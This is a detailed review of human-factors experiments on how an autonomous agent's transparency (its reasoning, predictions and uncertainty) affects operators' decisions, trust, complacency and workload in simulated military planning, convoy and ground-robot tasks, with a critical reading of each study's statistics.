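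Participants also rated the interface on the System Usability Scale, which has ten statements such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently". Both fuller displays scored higher than the Level 1 display and did not differ from each other.

### The follow-up experiment

The researchers said the first experiment left the role of uncertainty unclear because they had examined it only as part of Level 3. Stowers and others therefore ran a second experiment that separated uncertainty from projections, and first reported it in 2016. The journal version is *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020).

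Fifty-three students took part, and each used three displays. According to the 2016 report, one display had Levels 1 and 2, another added Level 3 projections, and the third added uncertainty as well. The agent was again right in five of eight missions. Every display included the agent's reasoning, so the experiment could not show again what reasoning adds to a plan alone.

Participants gave more correct responses when the display showed more information (F(2,104) = 10.31, partial eta squared = 0.17). F compares the variation between displays with the unexplained variation, and a value this large would be very unlikely if the displays made no difference. The partial eta squared means that the display accounted for about 17% of the variation left after setting aside stable differences between participants, which is a substantial effect for a change of display.

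This total combines hits and correct rejections, but Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was most evident in correct rejections and that proper use followed the same trend. If participants had only become more inclined to agree with the agent, correct rejections would have fallen. The follow-up therefore supports the first experiment on the main question, although less precisely. Bhaskara complained that the 2016 report gave no statistics for the hit rates. The researchers later stated that both rates were significantly higher with the fullest display than with Levels 1 and 2.

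That comparison only partly answers the experiment's question. The fullest display had both projections and uncertainty, and the sparsest had neither, so either addition or the two together might explain a difference between them. Barnes and colleagues credit uncertainty with improving performance overall. This fits the first experiment, if Bhaskara is right that its fullest display added only uncertainty, but the finding is weaker than the F value might suggest.

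The published descriptions of the displays also differ. The summary of the 2020 article lists three conditions: basic information, basic information with reasoning, and both with uncertainties. By that description, the experiment had a Level 1 condition and did not test projections separately. In both versions, participants did better when they had more information. The experiment is not a reliable basis for deciding whether projections are worth the screen space.

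### A few seconds more

Participants took a few seconds longer to decide when they had more to read, unlike in the first experiment. The difference was significant between the display with Levels 1 and 2 and the fullest display. NASA-TLX scores again did not change significantly. Stowers and colleagues (2020) attribute the delay to the extra information people had to process and describe it as a small loss of efficiency. The research group had reported no such loss in 2016.

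The results for time and workload may be connected. People who can take a little longer over a decision do not have to work harder, so their ratings of effort and time pressure can stay the same while the task slows down. If the task had not allowed the extra seconds, participants might have reported higher workload or made more mistakes.

Whether a few seconds matter depends on the decision. They matter little when a boat needs several minutes to reach its search area. But Barnes and colleagues describe an automatic defence against an incoming missile that an operator can override only until a time limit, after which the system acts by itself. A display that takes a few seconds longer to read could use up most of the time the operator has to intervene.

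The slower responses also mean that some of the follow-up's gain in accuracy may have come from longer deliberation and not from the content of the display. The experimenters could have tested this by making participants with the sparse display wait a few seconds before answering.

### Liking the display and using it well

In the follow-up, participants rated the interface most usable when it showed projections without uncertainty, and least usable when it showed uncertainty too. Yet they made their best decisions when it showed uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a conference paper on the interface's design, describes the same pattern. Its evaluation included a focus group, "flash testing" and an experiment. Usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance and people's reliance on key parts of the interface rose.

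If designers had tested the displays only by asking people which one they preferred, they would probably have removed the uncertainty information, which seems to have helped people most in refusing bad plans. However, the first experiment found no such drop in usability. The designers changed the graphics between the two experiments, so the later participants may have disliked the particular symbols or wording rather than the idea of an agent that reports its uncertainty. The fullest display was also the most crowded, which could have lowered its rating whatever the extra content was.

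The results for trust are less consistent. In one of the group's accounts, trust in the agent's analysis was highest with the uncertainty display, while trust in its suggestions was highest with projections and no uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues write that the trust scales showed no significant improvement when the display included uncertainty. In the follow-up, the researchers measured trust over the whole session and controlled for participants' prior attitudes, whereas in the first experiment they used only the ratings after one block. This may explain some of the difference between the experiments. The trust ratings did not correspond to the quality of decisions, since participants chose best with the uncertainty display, which did not clearly increase their trust in the agent's suggestions.

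### A critical agent and a complimentary one

An agent's manner might affect how readily people agree with it, apart from what it tells them. In *Agent transparency in mixed-initiative multi-UxV control*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2023) examine how such agents should communicate. The group's study of communication framing compared a critical agent with a complimentary one and varied how much information each displayed. Participants agreed with the critical agent more often when it displayed less information.

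With the critical agent, participants agreed less as the display gave more information. This suggests that fuller displays don't persuade people mainly by making the agent look competent, because agreement would then have risen. Participants who had few reasons to examine may have given more weight to the agent's tone or been reluctant to contradict it. Those who could see its reasoning could also base their decisions on that.

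That reading is speculative, and the evidence for it is thin. The sample was small, and the published counts of participants do not add up. The finding also concerns a combination of tone and display, which takes more participants to estimate reliably than the effect of either one alone. Most importantly, more frequent agreement with the agent does not show that participants made better choices. They may have accepted more right plans, more wrong ones or both, and a designer would need to know which before deciding that an agent should be polite. Still, the study gives future experimenters a reason to keep the tone of the messages constant when they vary the content.

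### An agent that is often wrong

The agent in both main experiments made three errors in every eight missions. A participant would have encountered several errors within about half an hour and had good reason to keep checking. Agents in military service would presumably be right much more often, so checking them would be less useful.

The rates from the first experiment give a rough estimate of how reliable the agent can be before operators would do better to accept every recommendation. The estimate assumes that operators keep accepting right plans and refusing wrong ones at the same rates even as the agent improves, and that both kinds of error do equal harm. With the Level 1 display, operators reach that point when the agent is right about 70% of the time. Adding reasoning raises it to about 84%, and adding uncertainty raises it to about 88%. Operators with the fullest display still refuse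 11% of good plans, so if the agent is right 95% of the time, they refuse more than twice as many good plans as bad ones.

Real operators would accept more of a reliable agent's plans, which is sensible, but they would also read its explanations less carefully and so might miss errors that the explanations could reveal. A later Australian experiment on a similar task suggests that this happens. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared aids that were right 65% and 90% of the time. Greater transparency removed the extra disuse of the less reliable aid, but not the extra misuse of the more reliable one. The IMPACT agent was right 62.5% of the time, much like the less reliable aid, so its results are good evidence that transparency helps people work with a mediocre agent, but much weaker evidence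 about an excellent one.

The assumption that accepting a bad plan and refusing a good one do equal harm is also strong. If accepting a bad plan does more harm, careful checking stays worthwhile at higher levels of reliability. Neither experiment gave the two errors different consequences, so participants had no particular reason to guard against one more than the other.

### Information that only the operator has

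All the agent's errors occurred because it lacked information that only the operator had, and Barnes and colleagues give a good reason for studying this situation. In their view, a human will know more about political implications and changing strategic objectives, while the agent may have precise algorithms for specific technical problems. Together they should do better than either alone, as long as the operator can see where the agent's information is out of date.

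Transparency is likely to work especially well when the operator can check accurate premises against a short list of messages. Other errors would be much harder to catch this way. If a faulty sensor misled both the agent and the operator, the agent's stated reasons would match everything the operator knew. If the agent weighed its factors badly, the operator would have to judge the weighting, which takes more expertise than noticing that a message contradicts an assumption.

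The explanations were also more dependable than those of many real systems, because the agent was simulated and the researchers could decide what reasons it gave. In the real IMPACT system, according to Barnes and colleagues, the operator cannot see the agent's processing and instead compares the resulting plans on measures such as fuel consumption and time to target. This comparison can be very useful, but it describes what the plans would achieve, not how the agent arrived at them. An operator who mistook it for the agent's reasoning might miss a flaw in how the agent generated both plans.

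The choice between two plans also made errors easier to correct. Whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was correct, so a participant who only suspected a problem could switch and be right. In the field, the back-up plan may also have faults, or the operator may have to repair the first plan. Participants could only accept one plan or the other, so the experiments do not show whether they could have repaired a plan. Barnes and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the experiments that transparency made operators better able to adjust the agent's plan to changing circumstances.

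Neither experiment included the control that Skraaning and colleagues later called for, in which people see both plans but no recommendation. Participants with the Level 1 display, who made about 68% of their decisions correctly, might therefore have done better without being told which plan the agent preferred. The recommendation may have led them to choose Plan A in missions where the messages supported Plan B.

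### Students with one decision at a time

The student participants had no experience of the vehicles, so a sentence saying which aircraft was the fastest was new information to them. A trained operator would already know this and might gain less from the reasoning display, or might use it better by spotting a wrong premise immediately. These experiments did not test trained operators, although the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which Barnes and colleagues quote, calls for interfaces that are readily understandable to "trained operators".

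Participants monitored their vehicles and read messages before each mission, but then had only one decision to make and no other tasks. Complacency mostly occurs when people have several tasks at once, so the experiments were unlikely to produce it. An operator in the full system would have to judge a new plan while earlier missions were still in progress. Bhaskara noted that researchers still needed to find out whether time pressure or additional work would undermine the benefits of transparency.

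The number of messages matters for the same reason. An operator can easily keep two relevant messages out of four in mind, but if only two out of forty were relevant, the operator might never connect the crucial one to the plan on the screen. A list of the agent's assumptions could then be more valuable than it was in the laboratory, because the operator could use it to work out which messages to look for. However, a busy operator might not read the list.

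Finally, the interface prompted participants when they had to decide. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) distinguish responding to an agent's proposals from supervising agents or only monitoring them. In the IMPACT experiments, the mission did not continue until the participant answered the proposal. An operator supervising a robot that acts by itself has to notice a problem before deciding what to do about it, and a clear explanation is of little use if the operator is looking elsewhere.

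## Experiments on complacency while guiding a convoy

The IMPACT participants had no other tasks while they decided, so they had little reason to become complacent, that is, to accept advice without checking it adequately. Wright and colleagues studied complacency with a busier task in two experiments, published together in 2017. In the first, people who saw the reason for the agent's advice accepted about a third as many wrong proposals as people who saw only the advice. Most of this improvement disappeared when the message also gave the age of the agent's information.

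### Guiding the convoy

Each participant guided three simulated vehicles through a town: their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle. The software agent, RoboLeader, proposed changes to the planned route. An icon on the map marked a possible hazard ahead, such as a bomb, a sniper or dense fog. Messages from command either confirmed the hazard or reported that it had cleared. RoboLeader proposed a detour in both cases, so the participant had to accept it if the hazard was real and refuse it if the road was clear.

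Each half-hour mission included six proposals. Of the 18 proposals over three missions, 12 were right and six were wrong. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal, after which the simulation paused until they decided. Between proposals, they watched camera feeds and clicked on armed people among civilians and friendly soldiers. They also answered questions from command about the situation.

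A message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were for other units. Each mission included 12 updates from command, only two of which meant that the participant should overrule the agent. The relevant messages were harder to find than in IMPACT, where two of every four mattered.

Sixty people completed each experiment. They came mostly from a university's pool of volunteers and were 21 years old on average. They trained for about 90 minutes and had to score 90% on a test before starting. The researchers dismissed five others for falling asleep during their sessions, so the work may have been monotonous as well as busy.

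### How the researchers scored complacency

Participants scored one point for each wrong proposal they accepted, so the complacency score ran from 0 to 6. The researchers interpreted this score alongside decision time, treating a slow wrong acceptance as more likely than a quick one to be an honest error of judgement. They separately counted refusals of right proposals, from 0 to 12, as a sign of distrust or poor awareness.

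Wright and colleagues point out that the map and command's messages contained everything participants needed to choose the route without RoboLeader. Every wrong acceptance was therefore avoidable in principle. But a participant who read the crucial message and forgot it before the proposal appeared would get the same point as one who never read it.

Participants in the first experiment also had little reason to avoid wrongly accepting a proposal. The instructions said that the proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route, so a wrong acceptance meant, at worst, an unnecessary detour. A cautious participant could have chosen to accept every proposal, and would have received the maximum complacency score.

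### Three versions of the message

The researchers assigned 20 participants in each experiment to each version of RoboLeader's message. These are typical messages from the first experiment:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | "Change to convoy path recommended" |
| With the reason | The same, plus "Activity in area: Dense Fog" |
| With the reason and its age | The same again, plus "TOR: 1 [h]", meaning that the report was an hour old |

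Wright and colleagues treat the third version as the most transparent, but a report's age is not a projection (Level 3), and the message does not include the agent's confidence.

It is also not obvious how to use the age of a report. Fog reported four hours ago may well have cleared, but a bomb reported then could easily still be there. The researchers hoped that the age would encourage participants to judge the quality of the information. They explained that it showed how long ago the agent had received the report, but not how to use it in a decision.

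Participants learned little from the reason, because the map icon already showed the hazard. The message may have helped by putting the hazard into words next to the recommendation, just when participants needed to compare it with command's report.

### The first experiment

In the first experiment, participants had information about hazards on their current route but none about the detour. The table gives each group's average results. As with the IMPACT results, the values of d′ and c are approximations calculated from group averages.

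| Message | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | Right proposals refused (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 1.36 | −0.79 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 2.21 | −0.23 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 1.68 | −0.69 |

Participants who were given no reason for the proposals accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Giving a reason reduced this share to about a fifth (p = .001), while refusals of right proposals hardly changed. Participants therefore became better at telling right advice from wrong and less inclined to agree.

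The improvement in sensitivity matters more than the change in bias. With a d′ of 1.36, a participant could get at most about 14 of 18 decisions right, wherever they placed their threshold. The group given no reason scored almost exactly that, so leaning towards agreement did little harm, at least if the two kinds of error are equally serious. These participants needed a better way to identify the wrong proposals, and seeing the agent's reason seems to have provided one.

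Adding the age of the report raised the acceptance rate for wrong proposals again, to 44% (p = .016 compared with the reason alone). Total accuracy fell by only one decision in 18, which was not a significant change. Participants who saw the age also refused slightly fewer right proposals, which offset a little of the harm.

The averages hide large differences between participants. Of the 20 participants who saw no reason for the proposals, six accepted all six wrong ones and accounted for more than half of the group's wrong acceptances. Only two in that group accepted none, compared with nine in the group that saw the reason and six in the group that also saw its age. In groups this small, a few people who accept every proposal can change the average considerably.

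### The second experiment

In the second experiment, participants could see hazards on both routes. The explanations were also longer, listing each hazard with its weight in RoboLeader's recommendation. For example, a possible bomb might be marked high and dense fog low. The third version also gave each hazard's age.

| Message | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | Right proposals refused (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | d′ | c |
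|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| With the reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 1.51 | 0.28 |
| With the reasons and their ages | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 1.32 | 0.01 |

None of the differences between these groups was significant. Participants rarely accepted wrong proposals even without reasons, so the reasons could not have reduced those errors much. There was more room to reduce refusals of correct proposals, but the reasons did not reduce those either.

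Comparing the two experiments shows that a complacency score can mislead on its own. Participants who saw only the recommendation accepted wrong proposals less than a third as often in the second experiment as in the first. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the environment can reduce complacency. But participants in the second experiment also refused more than four times as many right proposals, and their d′ was almost the same. They were more willing to refuse proposals in general, but not much better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

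This reluctance to accept advice reduced participants' accuracy somewhat, to about 13 correct decisions. At the same sensitivity, they could have made about 14 by leaning moderately towards acceptance, which makes sense when two-thirds of the advice is right. They would have made 12 by accepting all the advice without reading it.

Wright and colleagues recognise most of this problem. Participants in the second experiment saw one hazard on the original route and two on the detour, which gave them more grounds for refusing the detour, so the researchers say the low number of wrong acceptances is not very informative by itself. They also note that the second experiment added both the weights and the second route, so comparing the experiments can't separate the effect of knowing more about the roads from the effect of a fuller explanation.

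### Who did better

In the second experiment, differences between participants seemed to matter more than differences between messages. Participants with better working memory accepted fewer wrong proposals, and working memory accounted for about 8% of the variation. The researchers measured it by having participants remember letters while judging sentences. Participants with better spatial orientation and those who reported better control of their attention also tended to make more correct decisions.

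The researchers also used the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to automation. People with high scores refused fewer wrong proposals, as one would expect of complacent people. Unexpectedly, they also refused more right proposals and rated RoboLeader as less trustworthy and less usable. On this task, people with high scores seem to have been worse at judging the advice in general.

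Low scorers were significantly better than high scorers at refusing wrong proposals when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave none. The direct test of whether the message changed the effect of the scores was not significant, so this only hints that some people might make better use of an explanation than others. In the first experiment, the scores predicted nothing important, but a different ability, mental rotation, predicted performance. Some of these links are probably due to chance, because so many traits and outcomes were compared.

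A difference in scores between groups also weakens the second experiment's main result. By chance, the group that saw reasons without ages had 15 high scorers out of 20, compared with eight in the group that saw only the recommendation, and its average score was about four points higher. Each extra point was associated with 0.28 fewer correct decisions, so the group that saw reasons might have been expected to make about one fewer correct decision than the other. It did equally well, so the reasons may have had a modest benefit that the imbalance hid. This adjustment is rough, but even without the imbalance, an experiment with 20 people per group could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

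### What decision times add

In the first experiment, participants who saw the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances, but they made them fastest, in an average of 6.1 seconds compared with about eight seconds in the other two groups. Decision time should help to separate complacency from honest error. If speed indicates complacency, this group's wrong acceptances were the most complacent, although the researchers regard the group as the least complacent.

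Giving participants the reason for a proposal may have prevented all but careless errors. Participants who stopped to think could use the reason to catch a wrong proposal, so those who still accepted one had mostly done so without thinking. However, only 11 people in this group accepted any wrong proposals, and they may not have been typical of the group.

Participants took longer to decide in the second experiment than in the first, where decisions took roughly eight seconds. They took about 11 seconds when they saw only the recommendation and 12.5 seconds when they saw either kind of explanation. Participants who saw reasons without ages took 14.4 seconds to wrongly accept a proposal and 11.3 seconds to correctly refuse one. Wright and colleagues concluded that these participants had probably thought about the proposals and misjudged them. Participants who also saw ages took about 12.5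 seconds for both kinds of decision, which the researchers considered a possible sign of complacency.

This second inference is fragile. Later in the same report, when comparing the two experiments, the researchers give the average time for those wrong acceptances as 15.7 seconds instead of 12.4, for the same 12 people. If the later figure is right, wrong acceptances took longer than correct refusals in this group too, and the sign of complacency disappears. The later average also has a large standard deviation, 11 seconds, so one or two very slow decisions could account for much of the discrepancy.

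### Workload, gaze, awareness and trust

If the extra information overwhelmed participants, they should have reported a higher workload, noticed less around them or performed worse on their other tasks. The table shows the averages for the three versions of the message in each experiment.

| Measure | Exp. 1: none | Exp. 1: reason | Exp. 1: reason and age | Exp. 2: none | Exp. 2: reasons | Exp. 2: reasons and ages |
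|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.46 | 3.77 | 3.43 | 3.48 |
| Fixation length (ms) | 265 | 289 | 266 | 279 | 264 | 272 |
| Perception score | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Comprehension score | 11.4 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| Projection score | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
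| Threats detected | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| Trust (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

Wright and colleagues had expected workload to rise with each addition to the message. It did not rise significantly in either experiment, and participants who saw the ages reported the lowest workload in both. In the first experiment, these participants also reported the least frustration and time pressure, although the differences did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for tests of individual scales.

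The eye measurements are similar. Pupils were widest when RoboLeader gave only a recommendation. In the second experiment, they were significantly narrower when it also gave reasons (p = .039 for the comparison without ages), so the reasons may have made the task slightly easier. The number and length of fixations did not differ significantly. The first experiment's main eye-tracking analysis included only 12 people per group, too few to detect a small change.

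The awareness questions covered perception, comprehension and projection. Perception questions were about the surroundings, such as how many dump trucks the convoy had passed. For comprehension, participants explained why they were on their current route, and for projection they rated how safe it would be. Participants evidently lost points for wrong answers, since some finished below zero.

Comprehension did not improve significantly when RoboLeader gave its reasons, even though the message often contained the answer. In the first experiment, participants who also saw the age of the information scored higher on perception than those who saw only the reason (p = .019), and projection scores rose steadily across the three groups. Neither result appeared in the second experiment.

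In the first experiment, the group that saw only the reason made the best decisions and gave the lowest trust and usability ratings. Trust was highest in the group that saw the age. The reason-only group had caught more of RoboLeader's errors, so they had more cause to be critical of it. Chen and colleagues expected this with an unreliable agent. In the second experiment, the ratings were nearly identical across groups.

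### Why a report's age might lead people to defer

Wright and colleagues attribute the effect of the information's age to its ambiguity. A participant who sees "TOR: 4" has another fact to consider but no rule for weighing it. This makes the decision less clear, and the easiest way to settle it is to go along with the agent.

The direction of the errors supports this. In the first experiment, participants who saw the age accepted about 1.5 more wrong proposals than those who saw only the reason, and refused 0.35 fewer right ones. In the second, they accepted 0.6 more wrong proposals and refused 0.7 fewer right ones, though these differences were not significant. In both experiments, participants who saw the age agreed with RoboLeader more often, whether it was right or wrong. Later work also found this kind of bias.

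Participants accepted more wrong proposals but refused slightly fewer right ones. If the age had simply confused them, they should have made more of both errors.

Overload is a more serious rival explanation, partly because the same researchers have proposed it. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a separate analysis of eye movements and responses, concluded that participants given no reasons were probably complacent. Those given the most information were more likely overwhelmed by its amount or type and had difficulty taking it in. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had already linked increased effort to more complacent behaviour.

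Overload does not explain the results of the first experiment well. The age added a few characters to a short message, and the simulation waited while participants decided. Participants who saw the age reported less workload than the others, noticed more of their surroundings and detected as many threats. They also rated their effort no higher than the group given no reason did. Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where a message could contain three hazards, each with a weight and an age. Participants who saw all of this detected about seven fewer threats than those who saw the reasons without ages, a difference just short of significance (p = .052). However, they again reported the lowest workload of the three groups.

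Another explanation is that participants had no independent grounds for refusing a proposal. This may partly explain why so many accepted wrong advice in the first experiment, where they knew only that the detour was at least as safe. It cannot explain the effect of showing the age, because participants who saw it and those who didn't had the same map, messages from command and instructions.

Participants who saw a report's age may also have shifted their attention. Wright and colleagues suggest that these participants did better on the perception questions because they neglected the route decisions. That would be complacency in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't explain why seeing a report's age would lead them to neglect the route.

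Participants might also have found the report's age persuasive rather than ambiguous. "TOR: 1" makes a report look recent and precise, and a participant might give it more weight than an earlier message from command that the road was clear. If so, people would accept proposals based on one-hour-old reports more often than those based on six-hour-old ones, whereas ambiguity would raise acceptance at all ages. Wright and colleagues compare the groups but do not break down acceptances by the age of the report, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

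Ambiguity is a reasonable explanation for the deference, but it depends heavily on one significant comparison between two groups of 20. A direct test would teach half the participants a rule for using a report's age, for example that fog reports expire after two hours and bomb reports do not. If ambiguity causes the deference, the training should remove the deference. Another group could see an irrelevant serial number instead of the age, to test whether any extra item in the message has the same effect.

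The IMPACT results also suggest that the form of the information matters, since participants refused more wrong plans when the agent described what it did not know. The age of a report also indicates uncertainty, but participants have to work out what is uncertain and how much it matters. The errors in the two tasks were similar because the operator had newer information than the agent in both. Telling convoy participants that the agent had not checked whether the fog had cleared might therefore have been more useful than giving them the report's age in hours.

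### More information about the routes themselves

An earlier study, *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015), shows a similar difficulty with information about the options instead of the agent's reasoning. Participants directed a team of soldiers on foot through a city. The simulation paused at each decision point so the participant could choose the next stretch of road. The soldiers used energy as they walked and had to arrive with at least five units left. A second experiment added a robot, which had to arrive with at least ten units each of battery and fuel.

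The researchers gave participants one of three amounts of information. The simplest display was a map with three possible stretches of road, coloured by difficulty. The middle display added the resources each stretch would use, as text and as a bar graph. The fullest display also included predictive information, which the convoy messages lacked.

Participants decided much faster with the simplest display, and adding the robot slowed their decisions with all three displays. With the fullest display, they disagreed about which source of information was most useful. Many preferred sources that were unsuitable for completing the mission, so they did not necessarily use the right information even though the display showed it.

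These findings are sometimes a reason to keep displays simple, but they mainly concern time and preferences. Wright and colleagues do not report a clear drop in performance with more information in their summary, so the study is weaker evidence of harm than the first convoy experiment.

The experiment with the robot casts further doubt on decision time as a sign of complacency. With the two simpler displays, participants who failed the mission took no longer to decide than those who succeeded, but with the fullest display they took longer. People may decide quickly because they have not looked at the information, or slowly because they have been looking at the wrong part of it.

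## Experiments on monitoring and working with ground robots

In the planning and convoy experiments, the agent waited for the operator to accept or reject its proposal. A robot that travels with soldiers on foot cannot always wait for approval. It has to find its own way round obstacles while its teammates attend to other things and perhaps glance at it occasionally. Experiments with such robots mostly measure whether people know what the robot is doing, how much they trust it and how hard they work to keep track of it, and seldom measure whether they step in when they should.

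### A robot that travels with infantry

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad and travels on its own to a rally point. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the robot weighs competing goals, such as finishing the current mission and staying able to carry out later ones. It chooses an action, such as moving on, going around an obstacle or seeking cover, based on its surroundings, its remaining resources, the results of its past actions and the state of its human teammates. It also predicts what resources the action will use.

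The designers put the essentials into a small "at a glance" panel in a corner of the screen. One icon shows the robot's plan, another shows the main reason for it (saving time, for example), and a third shows the predicted resource use. Red blocks beside the third icon show how heavy that use will be, from one block for low to three for severe. A faint block marks uncertainty, so one solid block and one faint block mean that use will be at least low and possibly moderate. On the map, a blurred area around a hazard symbol means that the hazard's exact location is uncertain.

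The interface also shows the robot's estimate of what the squad is doing. If the soldiers have taken cover but the display shows them advancing, they can see that the robot is wrong before it acts on the mistake.

### The first displays

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early experiment with a simpler interface, in which a vehicle icon moved along a fixed path on a map. Three groups of 15 students each saw different information. The first saw only the robot's current status, shown by four icons for perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication that turned from green to yellow or red. The second also saw coloured zones on the map where shelling, jamming or rough ground might hinder the robot, or where conditions would help it. The third saw all this plus the robot's predicted status at the end of the route, with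 fainter colours marking uncertain zones.

| Measure (group average) | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four awareness questions that all groups could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust in automation, before and after (11–77) | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Trust in the robot, before and after (0–100) | 65.6, 65.3 | 75.3, 79.0 | 73.8, 73.0 |
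| NASA-TLX workload (0–100) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Usability (0–100) | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

The displays made no useful difference to awareness. A combined test on the four shared questions was significant (p = .014), but no comparison between individual groups was, and the group averages were almost the same. The researchers left the question about resources out of the comparison because the status-only group had no hazard zones on their screens and could not have known the answer, so the large gap on that question means little. Workload and usability did not differ significantly.

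Boyce and colleagues' main positive finding was that trust rose only in the group that saw status and zones. On the first trust scale, the change over the session differed between groups (p = .045), but no two groups differed significantly in follow-up comparisons. On the second scale, the change did not differ significantly between groups (p = .677). Before the task began, the groups already differed by almost seven points on the first scale, about twice the later rise in trust. The researchers considered the experiment better suited as a pilot study.

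At the end, the researchers asked participants which parts of the interface they had used or found useful. In the middle group, 11 people named the zones. In the group with the fullest display, only three named the zones, 12 named the current status icons, and nobody named the predictions or the uncertainty markings. People with the most information seem to have relied on the simplest part of it. Boyce and colleagues suspected that the predicted status icons looked too much like the current ones, and later versions of the interface used the panel of separate icons instead.

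The middle display is also a weak test of showing an agent's reasoning, because the zones described the ground but didn't show how the robot weighed one danger against another. Such constraints count as Level 2 information in the SAT model, but a person could learn all of them and still not know why the robot had chosen its route.

### Predictions and uncertainty

The next experiment used the icon panel and added information in four steps. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) reported that people kept track of the robot best, and trusted it most, when the display combined its plan, reasons and predictions. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, a journal article by Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), describes an experiment in which 60 participants watched the robot while looking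 for threats in a virtual environment. The two papers probably report the same experiment, so their agreement should not count as a replication.

Each participant used all four displays. The display affected rated trust somewhat more than awareness, which improved modestly. It accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust (eta squared = 0.097). Workload did not differ between displays, even though participants also had a second task.

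Adding uncertainty information did not increase trust further, just as it had not increased awareness. Average trust with the fullest display fell between the averages for the sparser displays and the display with predictions alone, and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment therefore leaves open whether uncertainty information reduced trust slightly or not at all.

This looks inconsistent with the first IMPACT experiment, where people refused more wrong plans when the agent stated what was uncertain. The difference may be due to the measure. The awareness questions in the squad-robot experiment covered the robot's status, its reasons and its predicted outcomes, whereas uncertainty information tells people how far to rely on a prediction. Uncertainty information might also make a factual question harder, since someone who sees one solid block and one faint one could reasonably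 answer either "low" or "moderate".

A fairer test would compare participants' estimates of how likely each outcome was with how often it occurred. Selkowitz and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their own awareness, which differs from confidence in the forecasts.

### Knowing what the robot is doing and correcting it

Participants in these experiments had no proposals to accept or refuse, so there are no hits or correct rejections from which to calculate sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c). *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2016) said of the squad robot and IMPACT together that user testing had shown better team performance and better-calibrated trust as transparency increased. The IMPACT results support the claim about performance, but the squad-robot results can't, because people who only watch a robot do not affect how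 well it performs.

The claim about calibration is doubtful too. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) note in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* that people in the 2016 squad-robot study rated the robot as more trustworthy when it displayed predictions and uncertainty, although its reliability had not changed. We can't tell whether this higher trust was better calibrated without knowing whether people had underrated the robot beforehand.

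People also rated the robot as more human-like when it displayed this information. That may be a drawback, because Hinds and others found in 2004 that people felt less responsible for a task when they worked with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one. This risk is still conjecture here, since nobody in the squad-robot studies had to take responsibility for anything. But it is a reason not to treat a favourable impression of a robot as a benefit in itself.

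Awareness scores are still useful because a soldier who does not know that the robot is about to cross open ground cannot stop it, so a display must convey the robot's plans. Good scores are necessary for good supervision but do not guarantee it. To test whether awareness leads to better decisions, an experimenter could give participants a stop button, make the robot choose badly in some encounters, and count both necessary and unnecessary stops.

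### When the robot makes mistakes

In the project's last experiment, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied the robot's reliability as well as its transparency. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants monitored simulated soldiers and the robot as they crossed a training course, and had to evaluate the robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events on the way, but the robot sometimes misunderstood what was happening and did the wrong thing.

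The robot's reliability affected people's opinions of it far more than its transparency did. People who saw an error rated the robot as less reliable and trusted it less, however much it explained. If it made no more errors, their reliability ratings slowly recovered, but they remained less confident in their own assessments than people who had never seen an error. They also found the unreliable robot less likeable, less intelligent and less safe. More transparency raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

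In every trial, the robot explained its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. The more transparent version also explained the logic underlying its decisions. The experiment therefore suggests that this further explanation does little to protect trust after an error, but it does not show how trust would have changed without any explanation.

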